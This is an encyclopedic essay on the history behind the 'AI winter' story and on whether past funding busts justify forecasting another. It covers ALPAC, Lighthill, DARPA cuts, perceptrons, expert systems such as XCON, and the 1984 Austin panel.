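# The AI winter story as inherited professional memory among researchers

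## What the AI winter story says and what people infer from it

An AI winter is a period in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI), and interest in it, fall sharply. The phrase dates from the 1980s. People in the field tell a story about their own past in which AI twice attracted funding on the strength of large promises and then lost that funding. Many researchers, investors and journalists infer from this story that the present boom in funding and expectations, which began in the 2010s, will end as the earlier ones did.

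### The two-winter account

In the usual version, AI became a research field in 1956, and its founders predicted that machines would soon do most of what human minds do. Most of them favoured symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by hand-written rules. A rival group built neural networks, systems of weighted connections that adjust as they train on data. Much of the American money came from DARPA, the US defence research agency, called ARPA before 1972. The programs solved small problems but failed on large ones, sponsors lost patience, and a first winter lasted from about 1974 to 1980. Enthusiasm returned with the expert system, a program that applies human specialists' rules to a narrow task such as configuring a computer order. Companies and governments spent heavily on expert systems until they found them costly to maintain and unreliable at the edges of their subject. From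 1987 into the 1990s, money and attention declined again in a second winter. Neural networks later returned on a far larger scale as deep learning, the basis of today's language models, and the present boom came with them.

Authors still repeat this account, including some well outside the core of the field. In *A brief history of AI* (2021), a review by researchers in medical imaging and engineering, Toosi, Saboury and colleagues wrote that AI had "essentially fallen apart twice in its lifetime". *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) lists the same two episodes as the conventional ones. The historian Thomas Haigh disagrees, arguing in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025), which compares published histories of AI's summers and winters, treats the field as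 a shifting portfolio of techniques, each with its own hype cycle, so that the overall history is many overlapping waves. If either objection is right, it changes the number of cases a forecaster has to work with.

### Forecasting from similar cases

Suppose a family wants to convert its loft. The builder goes through the job task by task and estimates twelve weeks. A neighbour ignores the plans and asks how the last ten loft conversions in the street turned out. Eight of them overran, most by about six weeks, so the neighbour expects eighteen weeks. The ten earlier conversions are the reference class, the past cases that the neighbour treats as similar enough to forecast from. The base rate of overrunning is how often it happened in that class, which is eight in ten. Taking the outside view means forecasting from how similar cases turned out and leaving aside the details of the present case.

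In an interview that Conversable Economist (2023) quotes, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman traced the idea to a school textbook that he and colleagues at the Hebrew University were writing some fifty years ago. The work was going well when, as he tells it in McKinsey Quarterly, he asked a colleague named Seymour how other teams with similar projects had fared. Seymour estimated that 40 percent had failed and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman concedes that this survey was informal, not scientific, but it gave the team information that was missing from its own plans.

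Collins, in *The outside view*, advises starting from the reference class and then adjusting cautiously for the unique features of the present case. The hard part is choosing the class. If half of the ten loft conversions were really rebuildings of whole houses, or if this builder fits a prefabricated frame that none of the others used, then eight in ten may be the wrong place to start. The forecaster has to judge which differences matter, because the arithmetic can't settle that. On the usual account, the history of AI offers only two cases, compared with the neighbour's ten.

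### The inference, premise by premise

People who forecast a winter from the story seldom spell out their reasoning. Written out, it looks like this:

1. AI has boomed before. (Historical.)
2. Each of those booms ended in a bust. (Historical.)
3. What is happening now is a boom of the same kind. (An assumption about similarity.)
4. Booms of the same kind end in the same way. (An assumption about similarity, and usually unspoken.)
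5. So the present boom will end in a bust.

Budgets, company records and membership lists can confirm or refute the historical claims, but not the claims about how similar the present is to the past. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator (2026) compares the expert systems boom with the present one, putting investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024. These figures show that investment has risen, but whether it is the same kind of rise depends on what drove each boom. A reader could take the difference in scale as a reason to expect a larger crash or as a sign that the two booms have little in common.

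The argument fails without the unspoken premise, because the fact that past booms ended in busts is not by itself evidence about the next one. Some people hold that premise as a cyclical prior, a belief they start with before looking at any evidence about the present. Others try to justify it by describing a mechanism that would make busts recur. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) proposes a psychological mechanism. In it, Melanie Mitchell argues that AI springs and winters repeat because fallacies in how the public, the press and experts think about intelligence lead them to overrate each new advance. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) locates the mechanism in markets. In its model of how a technology spreads, demand recovers quickly after a fall, suppliers race to meet it and overshoot, and each boom and each bust tends to be larger than the last. Either mechanism, if it is real and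 still operating, would support the forecast better than a count of two past busts. Each is also a specific claim that critics can dispute.

Senator distinguishes three ways a boom can end, while the conclusion people draw from the AI winter story allows only for a bust. Disillusionment is a collapse after inflated expectations, and Senator places expert systems in this category. Realism is a slow deflation as users learn what the technology can and cannot do. In an explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did after the hype of the late 1990s. The internet is a mixed case, though, because many of its investors lost heavily even though the technology went on to succeed.

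The conclusion also has no date. A forecast that winter will come some day is very hard to disprove and of little use for planning. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) were more specific in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They defined an "NLP winter" as a fall of at least 50 percent from the peak in both funding and job opportunities. Of those who took a side, 30 percent expected one within ten years and 62 percent within thirty, so the same people could seem sceptical or convinced depending on which figure a reader quotes.

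### Four things "winter" can mean

Even with a date attached, the word covers several different events.

- A fall in private investment. Venture capital dries up, share prices drop, and companies cancel projects. Fortune (2025) used the word this way when it asked whether investors' growing doubts about AI would turn into a winter.
- A cut in research funding. Government agencies and other sponsors stop paying for work in universities and laboratories, whatever investors are doing at the time.
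- A loss of prestige. Students choose other subjects, and researchers take the name "AI" off their proposals. Senator mentions "decision support" and "machine intelligence" among the substitutes.
- A capability plateau. AI systems stop improving for a long time, or improve much more slowly, even if money and attention hold up.

These can arrive together, and the people who gave the word its meaning expected several of them to. In 1984 the AI researcher Drew McDermott described a worst case, which he thought unlikely, at a conference panel published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). In it, government programmes collapse, every startup fails, large companies lose interest, nobody can get money for AI, and researchers rename their projects. Four decades later, Senator listed much the same signs of a winter: research money and industry investment disappear, firms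 shut down pilot projects, and proposals avoid the term. Neither list includes a halt in technical progress. McDermott does imagine particular projects failing, such as self-driving vehicles, but as a cause of the backlash. Senator writes that statistical learning, one of the roots of today's methods, first emerged from research labs during the second winter.

The four can also occur separately. Investors could lose fortunes on data centres while the models running in them keep improving. A government could cut university grants in the same year that companies double their spending. Systems could stop improving and still earn enough to keep investment high for years. Evidence for one of these is at best weak evidence for another, so a forecast of winter is unclear unless the speaker specifies which one they mean.

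When people talk about an AI winter, they seldom ask whether the term refers to funding or to technology. For example, a professor might tell new doctoral students, "Enjoy the money while it lasts. I saw one winter, and there will be another," while thinking of a research grant that a sponsor declined to renew in 1990. A student with a job offer from a startup concludes that the company will probably fail. Another student concludes that language models are about to stop improving and chooses a thesis topic on that basis. A visiting civil servant draws the same conclusion about language models and decides that rules for more capable systems can wait. The professor's experience supports a claim about grants. Nobody has said anything false, but the second student and the civil servant have inferred a claim about technology, for which a lost grant is hardly evidence.

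The NLP survey had the same problem even though it gave respondents a definition. Michael and colleagues could not tell why people expected funding and jobs to halve. Respondents might have expected innovation to stall, a few rich companies to monopolise state-of-the-art research, or NLP to merge into the rest of AI. Someone who expected that merger could also expect AI as a whole to flourish, yet would still be counted as predicting a winter.

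### Inherited memory

In 1984, McDermott described the unease among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years, who were drawing on their own careers. Most researchers today know the two winters from teachers, textbooks, talks and web pages rather than from experience, and in that sense their memory is inherited.

Survey data show that few researchers were working in the field during either episode. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey on machine consciousness of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of the 541 who gave their age, 480 were 45 or younger, so they were at most nine when the expert systems market began to fail in 1987. Seventeen were over 55, and only two were over 65, old enough to have begun research careers before 1980. Recent authors are a young group, many of them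 doctoral students, and a survey that included managers and retired professors would have older respondents. The NLP survey's 327 respondents skewed senior, but only a fifth had published their first NLP research before 2009, and the earliest had done so in 1985.

An inherited memory may be accurate, but that depends on who passed it on. Haigh worries about this because any slowdown in DARPA money hit a handful of elite laboratories hardest, and the researchers and graduates of those laboratories were the people most likely to give the keynote speeches and write the memoirs. Their account could be true of their own institutions but misleading about the many smaller groups that never had a large DARPA contract to lose.

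Researchers may also know less of this history than the idea of an inherited memory implies. Senator complains of "minimal awareness" of the earlier booms and busts among people who now argue about language models. The NLP survey offers some support, since many respondents took no side on the winter questions and said they were insufficiently informed, though they may just have been sensibly reluctant to predict funding decades ahead. Perhaps researchers mainly learn the term "AI winter" and the lesson that booms end badly, without the details of who cut what and why that they would need to check the forecast.

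Most of today's researchers know the two AI winters only at second hand, and it is unclear whether two episodes are good grounds for expecting the present boom to end in a bust. If they are, it is still unclear whether the bust would affect investors, university laboratories or the technology itself.

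## 1966 to 1980: the cuts later called the first winter

Later writers gave the name "first AI winter", which nobody used in the 1970s, to a series of separate setbacks in the United States and Britain. These setbacks involved different sponsors and had different causes. Several began in the 1960s, before the usual starting date of about 1974, and at least one had little to do with how well AI was working.

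### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

From the mid-1950s the US government paid researchers to make computers translate Russian, mainly to follow Soviet science. By 1963 the money came from the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian research. The three agencies asked the National Academy of Sciences for independent advice, and its Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, first met in April 1964.

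ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gave two grounds on which an agency might fund machine translation research. The field might be intellectually challenging and relevant to the agency's work, or the research might promise to save money or meet a need soon. The committee judged that most of the spending rested on the second ground, so it assessed machine translation as a customer would.

The committee found no shortage of human translators. One government translation service had 4,000 of them under contract and used only about 300 in an average month. After eight years, Georgetown University's machine translation project still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected version cost more than human translation and took slightly longer. In a test the committee cited, people who read raw machine translations of Russian physics documents were 21 percent slower than those who read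 human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.

ALPAC concluded that there was no prospect of useful machine translation. It recommended support for better tools for human translators and favoured basic research in computational linguistics, the study of language by computer. An academy committee that reviewed the report feared that agencies would take it as a reason to stop paying for that research too. Pierce therefore added a statement that $2.5 million to $3 million a year, spread over four or five centres, would be reasonable. In the journal Science, Nelson (1967) presented the report as a victory for human beings over the computer.

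Histories usually put the money spent before the report at $20 million. The committee's accounts, in the National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*, come to $19,806,696, with $11.9 million from Defense, $6.6 million from the NSF and $1.3 million from the CIA. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks American research on machine translation received nearer $12 million or $13 million. The larger total includes almost $1.4 million for linguistics at the University of Pennsylvania, which people did not regard as translation work even at the time. It also includes Air Force grants, perhaps two-thirds of which went on developing computer equipment.

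Hutchins holds that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, but his dates show a more gradual decline. The projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had stopped in 1962, Georgetown received no funding after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. Wayne State University carried on until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. In *The Future of MT*, Troike (1976) wrote that government support had virtually disappeared because of the report. He thought its conclusion was not strictly justified, since scientists at two laboratories had chosen machine translation when human translation was also available. Even so, he called the reduction in support "timely", because the existing programmes had largely exhausted what was then possible.

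Translation researchers lost funding in this episode. ARPA continued to fund AI generously at MIT and Stanford through the rest of the decade.

### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

The next setback affected neural networks. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in a university laboratory with US Navy money. The simplest version has a single layer of units. Each unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights.

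In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such networks cannot compute. The standard illustration is exclusive-or, a function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t, so that the unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t. To compute exclusive-or it has to satisfy four conditions:

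- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so t ≥ 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Because t is at least 0, 2t is at least as large as t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training can't find any. A graph shows the same thing. The four pairs of inputs are the corners of a square, and the unit can only divide them with one straight line, which can't separate two opposite corners from the other two.

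A second layer solves the problem. One unit outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, another outputs 1 only when both are, and a final unit subtracts the second result from the first. Researchers already knew in 1969 that networks with more layers did not have this limit, but they lacked a good way to train them. A practical method did not become widely known until the mid-1980s.

Writers usually cite the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig for the effect of *Perceptrons* on funding. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016), which reviews old predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes their statement that money for neural-network research "soon dwindled to almost nothing" as a result of the book. This is weaker evidence than the ALPAC accounts because it gives no dated decision or sum. Symbolic AI was also already attracting most of the prestige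 and money, so *Perceptrons* may have hastened a decline that had already begun, and historians still argue about how much it mattered. Whatever the cause, the decline hurt people who worked on neural networks, while Minsky's own laboratory worked on symbolic AI.

### The Lighthill report

In Britain the central document is a survey by James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, requested it, though some retellings say Parliament did. The council, chaired by Brian Flowers, was receiving more and more applications for AI research and wanted an opinion from outside the field. Lighthill finished in July 1972, and in 1973 the council published his survey, with comments by four other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He described it as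 the personal view of a lay person after two months of reading and correspondence. His expenses claim, which the historian Agar (2020) cites in *What is science for?*, was for 39 full days at £12.60 a day.

Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or recognise speech. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B was the bridge between them. He identified it with building robots, but also included programs that solved puzzles or moved imaginary blocks about a table. He thought that A and C had clear aims and a respectable if disappointing record, and that B had neither good results nor a good reason to exist. His argument relied heavily on this classification, because if B failed, there was no single field called AI to support, and the council could treat automation as engineering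 and brain modelling as biology.

He singled out one general cause of disappointment, the combinatorial explosion. If a program plans by trying every possible sequence of moves, with ten moves available at each step, it must try 100,000 sequences to plan five steps ahead and ten billion to plan ten. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time, since 1,000 is 10³. A method that works on a toy problem may therefore be hopeless on a real one, and faster hardware helps very little.

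Lighthill argued that programs could avoid the combinatorial explosion when people built in a large amount of detailed knowledge about the problem. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. He thought this weakened the case for general methods, because the intelligence came from the people who supplied the knowledge. In the 1980s, the builders of expert systems used the same observation as the basis for commercial products.

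John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, objected in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill had named many authors he had consulted but no specific papers. He also replied that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. That was a fair answer to any suggestion that they had overlooked it, but it did not give them a way round the problem. McCarthy's complaint about Lighthill's categories was more damaging. Agar reports that he wrote that if the categories were taken seriously, most AI researchers would have no point of contact with Lighthill. The only category for people who wanted to understand intelligence as such, in machines or brains, was the one Lighthill wanted to close.

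Agar's archival research shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, although his report was supposed to be independent. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer strong and connects it with the council's worries about costs at Edinburgh, Britain's largest AI centre, where researchers were also pressing for an American computer. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, goes further and writes that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory there. Agar puts more weight on Lighthill's lifelong conviction that the best research stays close to practical problems. Both explanations could be true, since the council may have chosen Lighthill because he was likely to give the answer it wanted.

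Agar also found that Lighthill's map of the field closely resembles one Michie drew for the same council in the mid-1960s. Michie's diagram was shaped like a dumbbell, with advanced computer science at one end, the study of the nervous system at the other, and a bridge between them marked with a question mark.

The cuts damaged AI research in Britain, though accounts differ on how badly. According to some histories that Muehlhauser read, the government ended support for AI in all but two universities. The overview attached to the online edition of the *Lighthill Report* describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, with research continuing but no major new effort until 1982. At Edinburgh, which reorganised its AI groups in 1974, the department was down to four academic staff by 1979, according to Williams (2024). But in a November 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed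 that the changes following his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, with Michie out of the way. Only a month earlier, two other scientists had recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which is hard to reconcile with his claim.

It is much less certain that the report did harm outside Britain. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, announcing a talk based on his memories as a young researcher who had arrived at Edinburgh in 1971, Bundy (2019) wrote that the report led to drastic cuts across the world. Haigh finds it unclear whether a report on one controversial British laboratory had this effect, or how it could have. American sponsors had their own reasons to change course, and the most important one predated the report.

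### DARPA and the Mansfield Amendment

During the 1960s ARPA funded AI laboratories with very few conditions. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, believed in backing people instead of projects. According to Haigh, well-connected groups faced no formal competition and did not have to promise specific results. The agency reportedly spent more on AI than everyone else in the world combined, with most of the money going to MIT and Stanford.

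The Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, required defence research money to go to work with a direct military purpose. Accounts disagree about when this restriction began. Haigh dates it to 1973, together with the agency's change of name from ARPA to DARPA, but Congress passed the amendment in 1969 and the name changed in 1972. The earlier date means that American policy began to shift before the council in London commissioned Lighthill.

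Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment during the Vietnam War, when many members thought the military had too much influence over universities and wanted civilian agencies to pay for basic research. Its purpose had nothing to do with AI. Responsibility for basic research gradually moved towards the NSF. DARPA's managers attached more conditions to each contract, and laboratories that had received open-ended support now had to explain how their work would help the armed forces. The laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon were the most exposed because they had received the most money on the old terms.

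Some researchers blamed their own colleagues. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, told the historian Daniel Crevier that laboratories had promised DARPA too much and delivered less, then felt unable to promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. He recalled people at the agency saying that certain groups would be taught a lesson by having contracts worth $2 million a year cut to almost nothing. This is one man's recollection, but it is compatible with the amendment also having played a part, since managers could use the new rules to cut a laboratory they had lost patience with or find a military project for one they wanted to help.

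The two explanations still lead to different predictions. If the law was the main cause, funding for other basic computing research at DARPA should have fallen about as much as funding for AI, whereas if broken promises were the main cause, AI funding should have fallen more.

### The end of the speech programme

DARPA's speech understanding programme is the usual example of a sponsor punishing AI for failure. It began in 1971 as a five-year effort to build systems that could understand spoken sentences, using a limited vocabulary, at close to the speed of speech. In the familiar version, DARPA expected a system that could obey a pilot's commands, discovered that Carnegie Mellon's system understood words only in certain sequences, felt cheated, and cancelled a $3 million-a-year contract in 1974.

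The date is hard to reconcile with the programme's record. Carnegie Mellon was still taking part in 1976, the planned end of the five years, when it demonstrated two systems alongside others from Bolt, Beranek and Newman and from a partnership of System Development Corporation and the Stanford Research Institute. HARPY, one of the Carnegie Mellon systems, came closest to the original targets. It did so by storing information in advance about the sentences a speaker might say, which limited its use for other tasks. It would be reasonable for researchers who had worked to the written goals to feel that they had nearly met them, and for an agency that wanted a voice-controlled cockpit to be disappointed.

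The programme seems to have run for its planned term and left its sponsor unimpressed, rather than being suddenly cancelled. The episode was also a poor guide to the technology's prospects. Lighthill had written in 1972 that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", but companies later built successful speech products with statistical methods that the Carnegie Mellon group had helped to develop.

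### What researchers expected in 1972

The usual explanation for all these cuts is that the field had promised too much, and some of its founders certainly had. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Lighthill mentions letters that respected scientists wrote in 1972, raising the possibility of an all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s.

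Not everyone in the field held these views. In 1972 Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working on or close to machine intelligence when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent expected it within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding). Nearly three-quarters therefore expected to wait more than 20 years. The survey was small, and Michie seems not to have asked respondents how confident they were, but it shows that expectations were already mixed before the council published Lighthill's criticism.

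Muehlhauser also found that later writers exaggerate some of the early predictions. One they often cite comes from a 1970 Life magazine article, in which Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Researchers Darrach had interviewed complained of invented quotations, and the article contains plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". Muehlhauser still concludes that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that most researchers had become more careful by the early to mid-1970s. Some of that caution may have come from the cuts, but it was already visible in the survey in 1972.

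### Was there a first winter?

In Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that the field kept growing, citing first the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computing. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, the end of what people usually regard as the worst years. Its membership grew about 23 percent a year between 1973 and 1978, compared with about 19 percent a year over the previous four years. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

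His other measure is how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in Google's collection of digitised books. Its use stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age, then recovered by 1970 and rose steadily until 1980. The field was also becoming more like an established academic subject. Nearly 1,000 people registered for its international conference in 1977, and researchers founded an independent American association in 1979. In the slides for his talk *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977.

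The AI researcher Nils Nilsson also supports Haigh. In a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, Nilsson calls the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". He agrees that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report made things difficult for basic research, but says the promise of applications kept up overall funding from government and industry. If he is right, the first winter, usually dated 1974 to 1980, falls almost entirely within a boom. Nilsson's statement addresses funding more directly than Haigh's figures do. However, it is a summary by someone who worked at one of the major laboratories, and his boom includes the years when companies were rushing into expert systems, so it is weaker evidence about 1976 than it may seem.

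A student, or an engineer with a passing interest, could join SIGART without a research grant or a job in AI, and a researcher at MIT whose contract had been halved would probably have stayed a member. If the three largest laboratories in a field each lost a third of their money while fifty small departments each hired one lecturer and started an AI course, membership, conference attendance and textbook sales would all rise, but the people at the large laboratories would still be right to remember a bad decade. The SIGART Bulletin described a field roughly like this a few years later, with a few prominent sites, many small ones, and some interested people scattered across other subjects.

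Another weakness of counting words is that critics of AI use the phrase "artificial intelligence" as often as its supporters do, so a public row about whether the subject deserves money will add to the count. Neither measure is much use for Britain, since the ACM was mainly an American society and the book collection covers English in general. Haigh's figures are good evidence against a broad loss of interest in AI during the 1970s, but they are weak evidence about grants and almost no evidence about the British contraction.

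Both accounts may therefore be partly right, in which case the first winter was one or more local events. It might also have been a change in who funded the field. If the NSF and industry replaced the money DARPA withdrew, a laboratory director would have experienced a crisis while the field's total funding stayed level.

Funding records could settle most of this. They would need to show AI spending for each year from about 1965 to 1982, separately for DARPA, the other American military agencies, the NSF, the Science Research Council and industry, and the amount each large laboratory received. They should also separate neural networks and machine translation from symbolic AI, and include DARPA's other computing research for comparison. The figures need adjusting for inflation, because American prices roughly doubled between 1970 and 1980. Counts of research posts at the same laboratories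 would show whether people lost jobs or only had to rewrite their proposals. A deep fall in total real spending after 1973 would support the usual story, even though SIGART was growing. If the total held steady while the shares of MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Edinburgh fell, Haigh would be right about the field as a whole, though the memoirs would still be right about those laboratories.

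## 1980 to 1999: the 1984 warning and the expert systems collapse

Nearly all the sponsors that lost patience with AI in the 1970s were government agencies. In the 1980s companies also put money into AI, by buying expert systems and investing in the firms that sold them, so the next bust affected a commercial market as well as research grants. Even Haigh, who rejects the first winter, accepts this one. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), he calls it the real AI winter and describes a two-decade slump.

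### How an expert system worked

An expert system had three parts. A list of if-then rules recorded what specialists knew about a task, and a working memory held the facts of the case. An inference engine repeatedly compared the rules with the facts, each time applying a rule whose conditions the facts satisfied.

Suppose a computer maker wants to check its customers' orders, and a specialist supplies two rules:

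1. If the order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no slot in any cabinet, add a cabinet and put the controller in it.

A customer orders a disk drive and one cabinet, but other parts already fill the cabinet. On the first cycle only rule 1 fits the facts, so the engine adds a controller to the order. The new controller has no slot, so on the second cycle rule 2 fits and the engine adds a cabinet. On the third cycle no rule fits and the program stops. Nobody had to write the sequence of steps in advance, and in principle people could extend the program one rule at a time.

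Now the manufacturer releases a drive with a built-in controller. The engine still applies rule 1, which adds a controller the customer does not need, and then rule 2, which adds a cabinet to hold it. A clerk would wonder why one small drive needs a second cabinet, but the program contains nothing about computers beyond its two rules. Engineers call a program brittle when it works well on the cases its programmers foresaw but fails badly just outside them. To fix the error, someone has to add an exception to rule 1 and then check every other rule that depends on the result.

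Some systems attached numbers to their rules. Gabriel's talk about his career, *AI* (2024), quotes a rule from MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections. If an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, the rule gives evidence of strength 0.6 that it belongs to the group bacteroides. These numbers, called certainty factors, ran from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Critics at the time complained that programmers just adjusted them until the answers came out right.

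### XCON and the market

The best-known commercial expert system belonged to Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer manufacturer that let customers choose the combination of parts in their computers. Some orders lacked essential components, and others included parts that would not work together. Technical editors had to check every order, which delayed production. Polit recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that many earlier attempts to automate the job had failed.

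John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon (not Drew McDermott of Yale) built the program that DEC renamed XCON. He recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981) that the first version had about 250 rules and took three months of one person's time. He then showed its output to DEC's experts, who pointed out exceptions, and within five months it had 750 rules. He was surprised that the special situations needed twice as many rules as the basic task. In late 1979 six experts examined its results for 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to correct. Ten of these concerned details that staff did not normally work out. DEC put the program into regular use in January 1980.

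At the height of the boom, Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON saved $25 million a year. DEC later claimed more than $40 million a year for XCON and a related system. Both figures probably come from DEC, which had an interest in the technology's reputation because it had long been the main supplier of computers to AI laboratories. According to Time, XCON was for several years the only commercial system from which other firms could judge what expert systems were worth. Those firms were therefore generalising from one success, on a task that John McDermott later thought had been exactly the right size. He said DEC would probably never have adopted the program if he had started with the company's older and more complicated PDP-11 computers, as he nearly did.

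Many other companies followed. IBM had 50 systems running and expected the number to double each year. Du Pont had 200 and expected 2,000 by 1990. New firms sold rule-writing tools, consulting and computers designed for Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used.

Founders of AI companies needed venture capital, and this affected the market forecasts. Gabriel, who started a Lisp company called Lucid in 1984, remembers working with his co-founder on "the most outrageous predictions of market sizes that didn't revolt us as scientists". One forecast put the expert systems market at $4 billion. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) reports that the actual market was about a tenth of that size.

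Governments added their own money. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers for logical reasoning. The Stanford researcher Edward Feigenbaum campaigned successfully to present it as an economic threat to the United States. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. The agency promised Congress direct military uses, including a self-driving vehicle. Britain and the European Community set up programmes too.

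### The cost of upkeep

DEC's XCON grew well beyond the few hundred well-chosen rules that Feigenbaum maintained could match a skilled professional. It had 750 rules when the company received it, about 1,000 a year or so later, 2,500 by 1984 and 6,200 by 1987. By then, roughly half of them changed every year as DEC altered its products. The company began writing a successor in a new rule language to make these changes easier.

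As early as 1984, Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC had given maintenance to engineers who were mostly not AI specialists and did not know the language the program was written in. They needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. The company then set up a fourteen-week training course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. By 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

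Even if each of those people cost DEC $100,000 a year, the total would have been about $6 million, well below the savings it claimed. A company with a smaller problem had less to save but still had to hire specialists, whose wages the boom had driven up. Haigh thinks the market failed mainly because firms that bought software to automate expertise had to employ new experts to maintain it.

Senator emphasises technical faults, including brittleness, inability to learn and trouble with uncertain information. He adds that many systems did only a small part of a professional's job. A program that diagnosed disease well saved doctors little time, because they spend most of their day on other things.

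Gill tested such explanations with a telephone survey of systems from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. By 1992, companies had abandoned most of them or let them fall into disuse, while about a third continued to thrive. The short-lived systems declined because users did not accept them, developers left, priorities changed, or nobody managed the move from building the system to maintaining it. Technical performance and cost were generally not the cause. The survey is better evidence than XCON's history alone because it covers many systems, although people who had worked on a failed project may have preferred to blame its management. The explanations also overlap, because when developers leave, the rules go out of date and the program gives wrong answers.

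### The panel at Austin

In August 1984, with the boom still growing, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel at its annual conference in Austin, Texas, on whether expectations had risen too high. Drew McDermott introduced the panel with a worst case set five years ahead, in 1989, which he said "some" already called the "AI Winter". The phrase echoed "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke from a nuclear war would chill the planet. McDermott said he did not think the scenario very likely, "nor even a milder version of it", but he wanted researchers to guard against it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

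Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for Science, spoke first. He had just come from a seminar where members of the public discussed AI, and he had found both exaggerated hopes and exaggerated fears. People worried about surveillance, losing their jobs and becoming cogs in a machine. He advised researchers to take those worries seriously and to decide on their message before a journalist called, but he made no forecast about funding.

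Roger Schank of Yale, who had founded companies himself, thought the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" but was afraid of big business. Large corporations were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people, so they staffed them with employees who had read a book or two. He feared that these groups would produce less than the companies expected, and that the companies' presidents would then complain to senior people at the Department of Defense that they had spent millions on AI and had nothing to show for it.

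Schank also thought the field was neglecting its science. Researchers could earn more in startups, and students were coming to believe that a doctorate meant building another expert system. A DARPA official had told him that there were too few researchers to spend the agency's research money. When a former student asked him whether doomsday was coming, Schank said yes.

Ronald Ohlander of DARPA set out four possibilities:

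- Growth would continue unabated.
- The industry would go through a shakeout and some realignment.
- Disillusionment would return the field to its position four or five years earlier.
- McDermott's worst case would happen.

Ohlander expected interest in AI to continue, with a shakeout among both makers of AI computers and expert systems companies. He thought government funding would hold up and probably increase. An audience member asked whether DARPA might treat AI as it had treated speech research in the 1970s. Ohlander had not been at the agency then, but he understood that it had sacrificed the speech programme to newer interests, and he saw no chance of a repeat.

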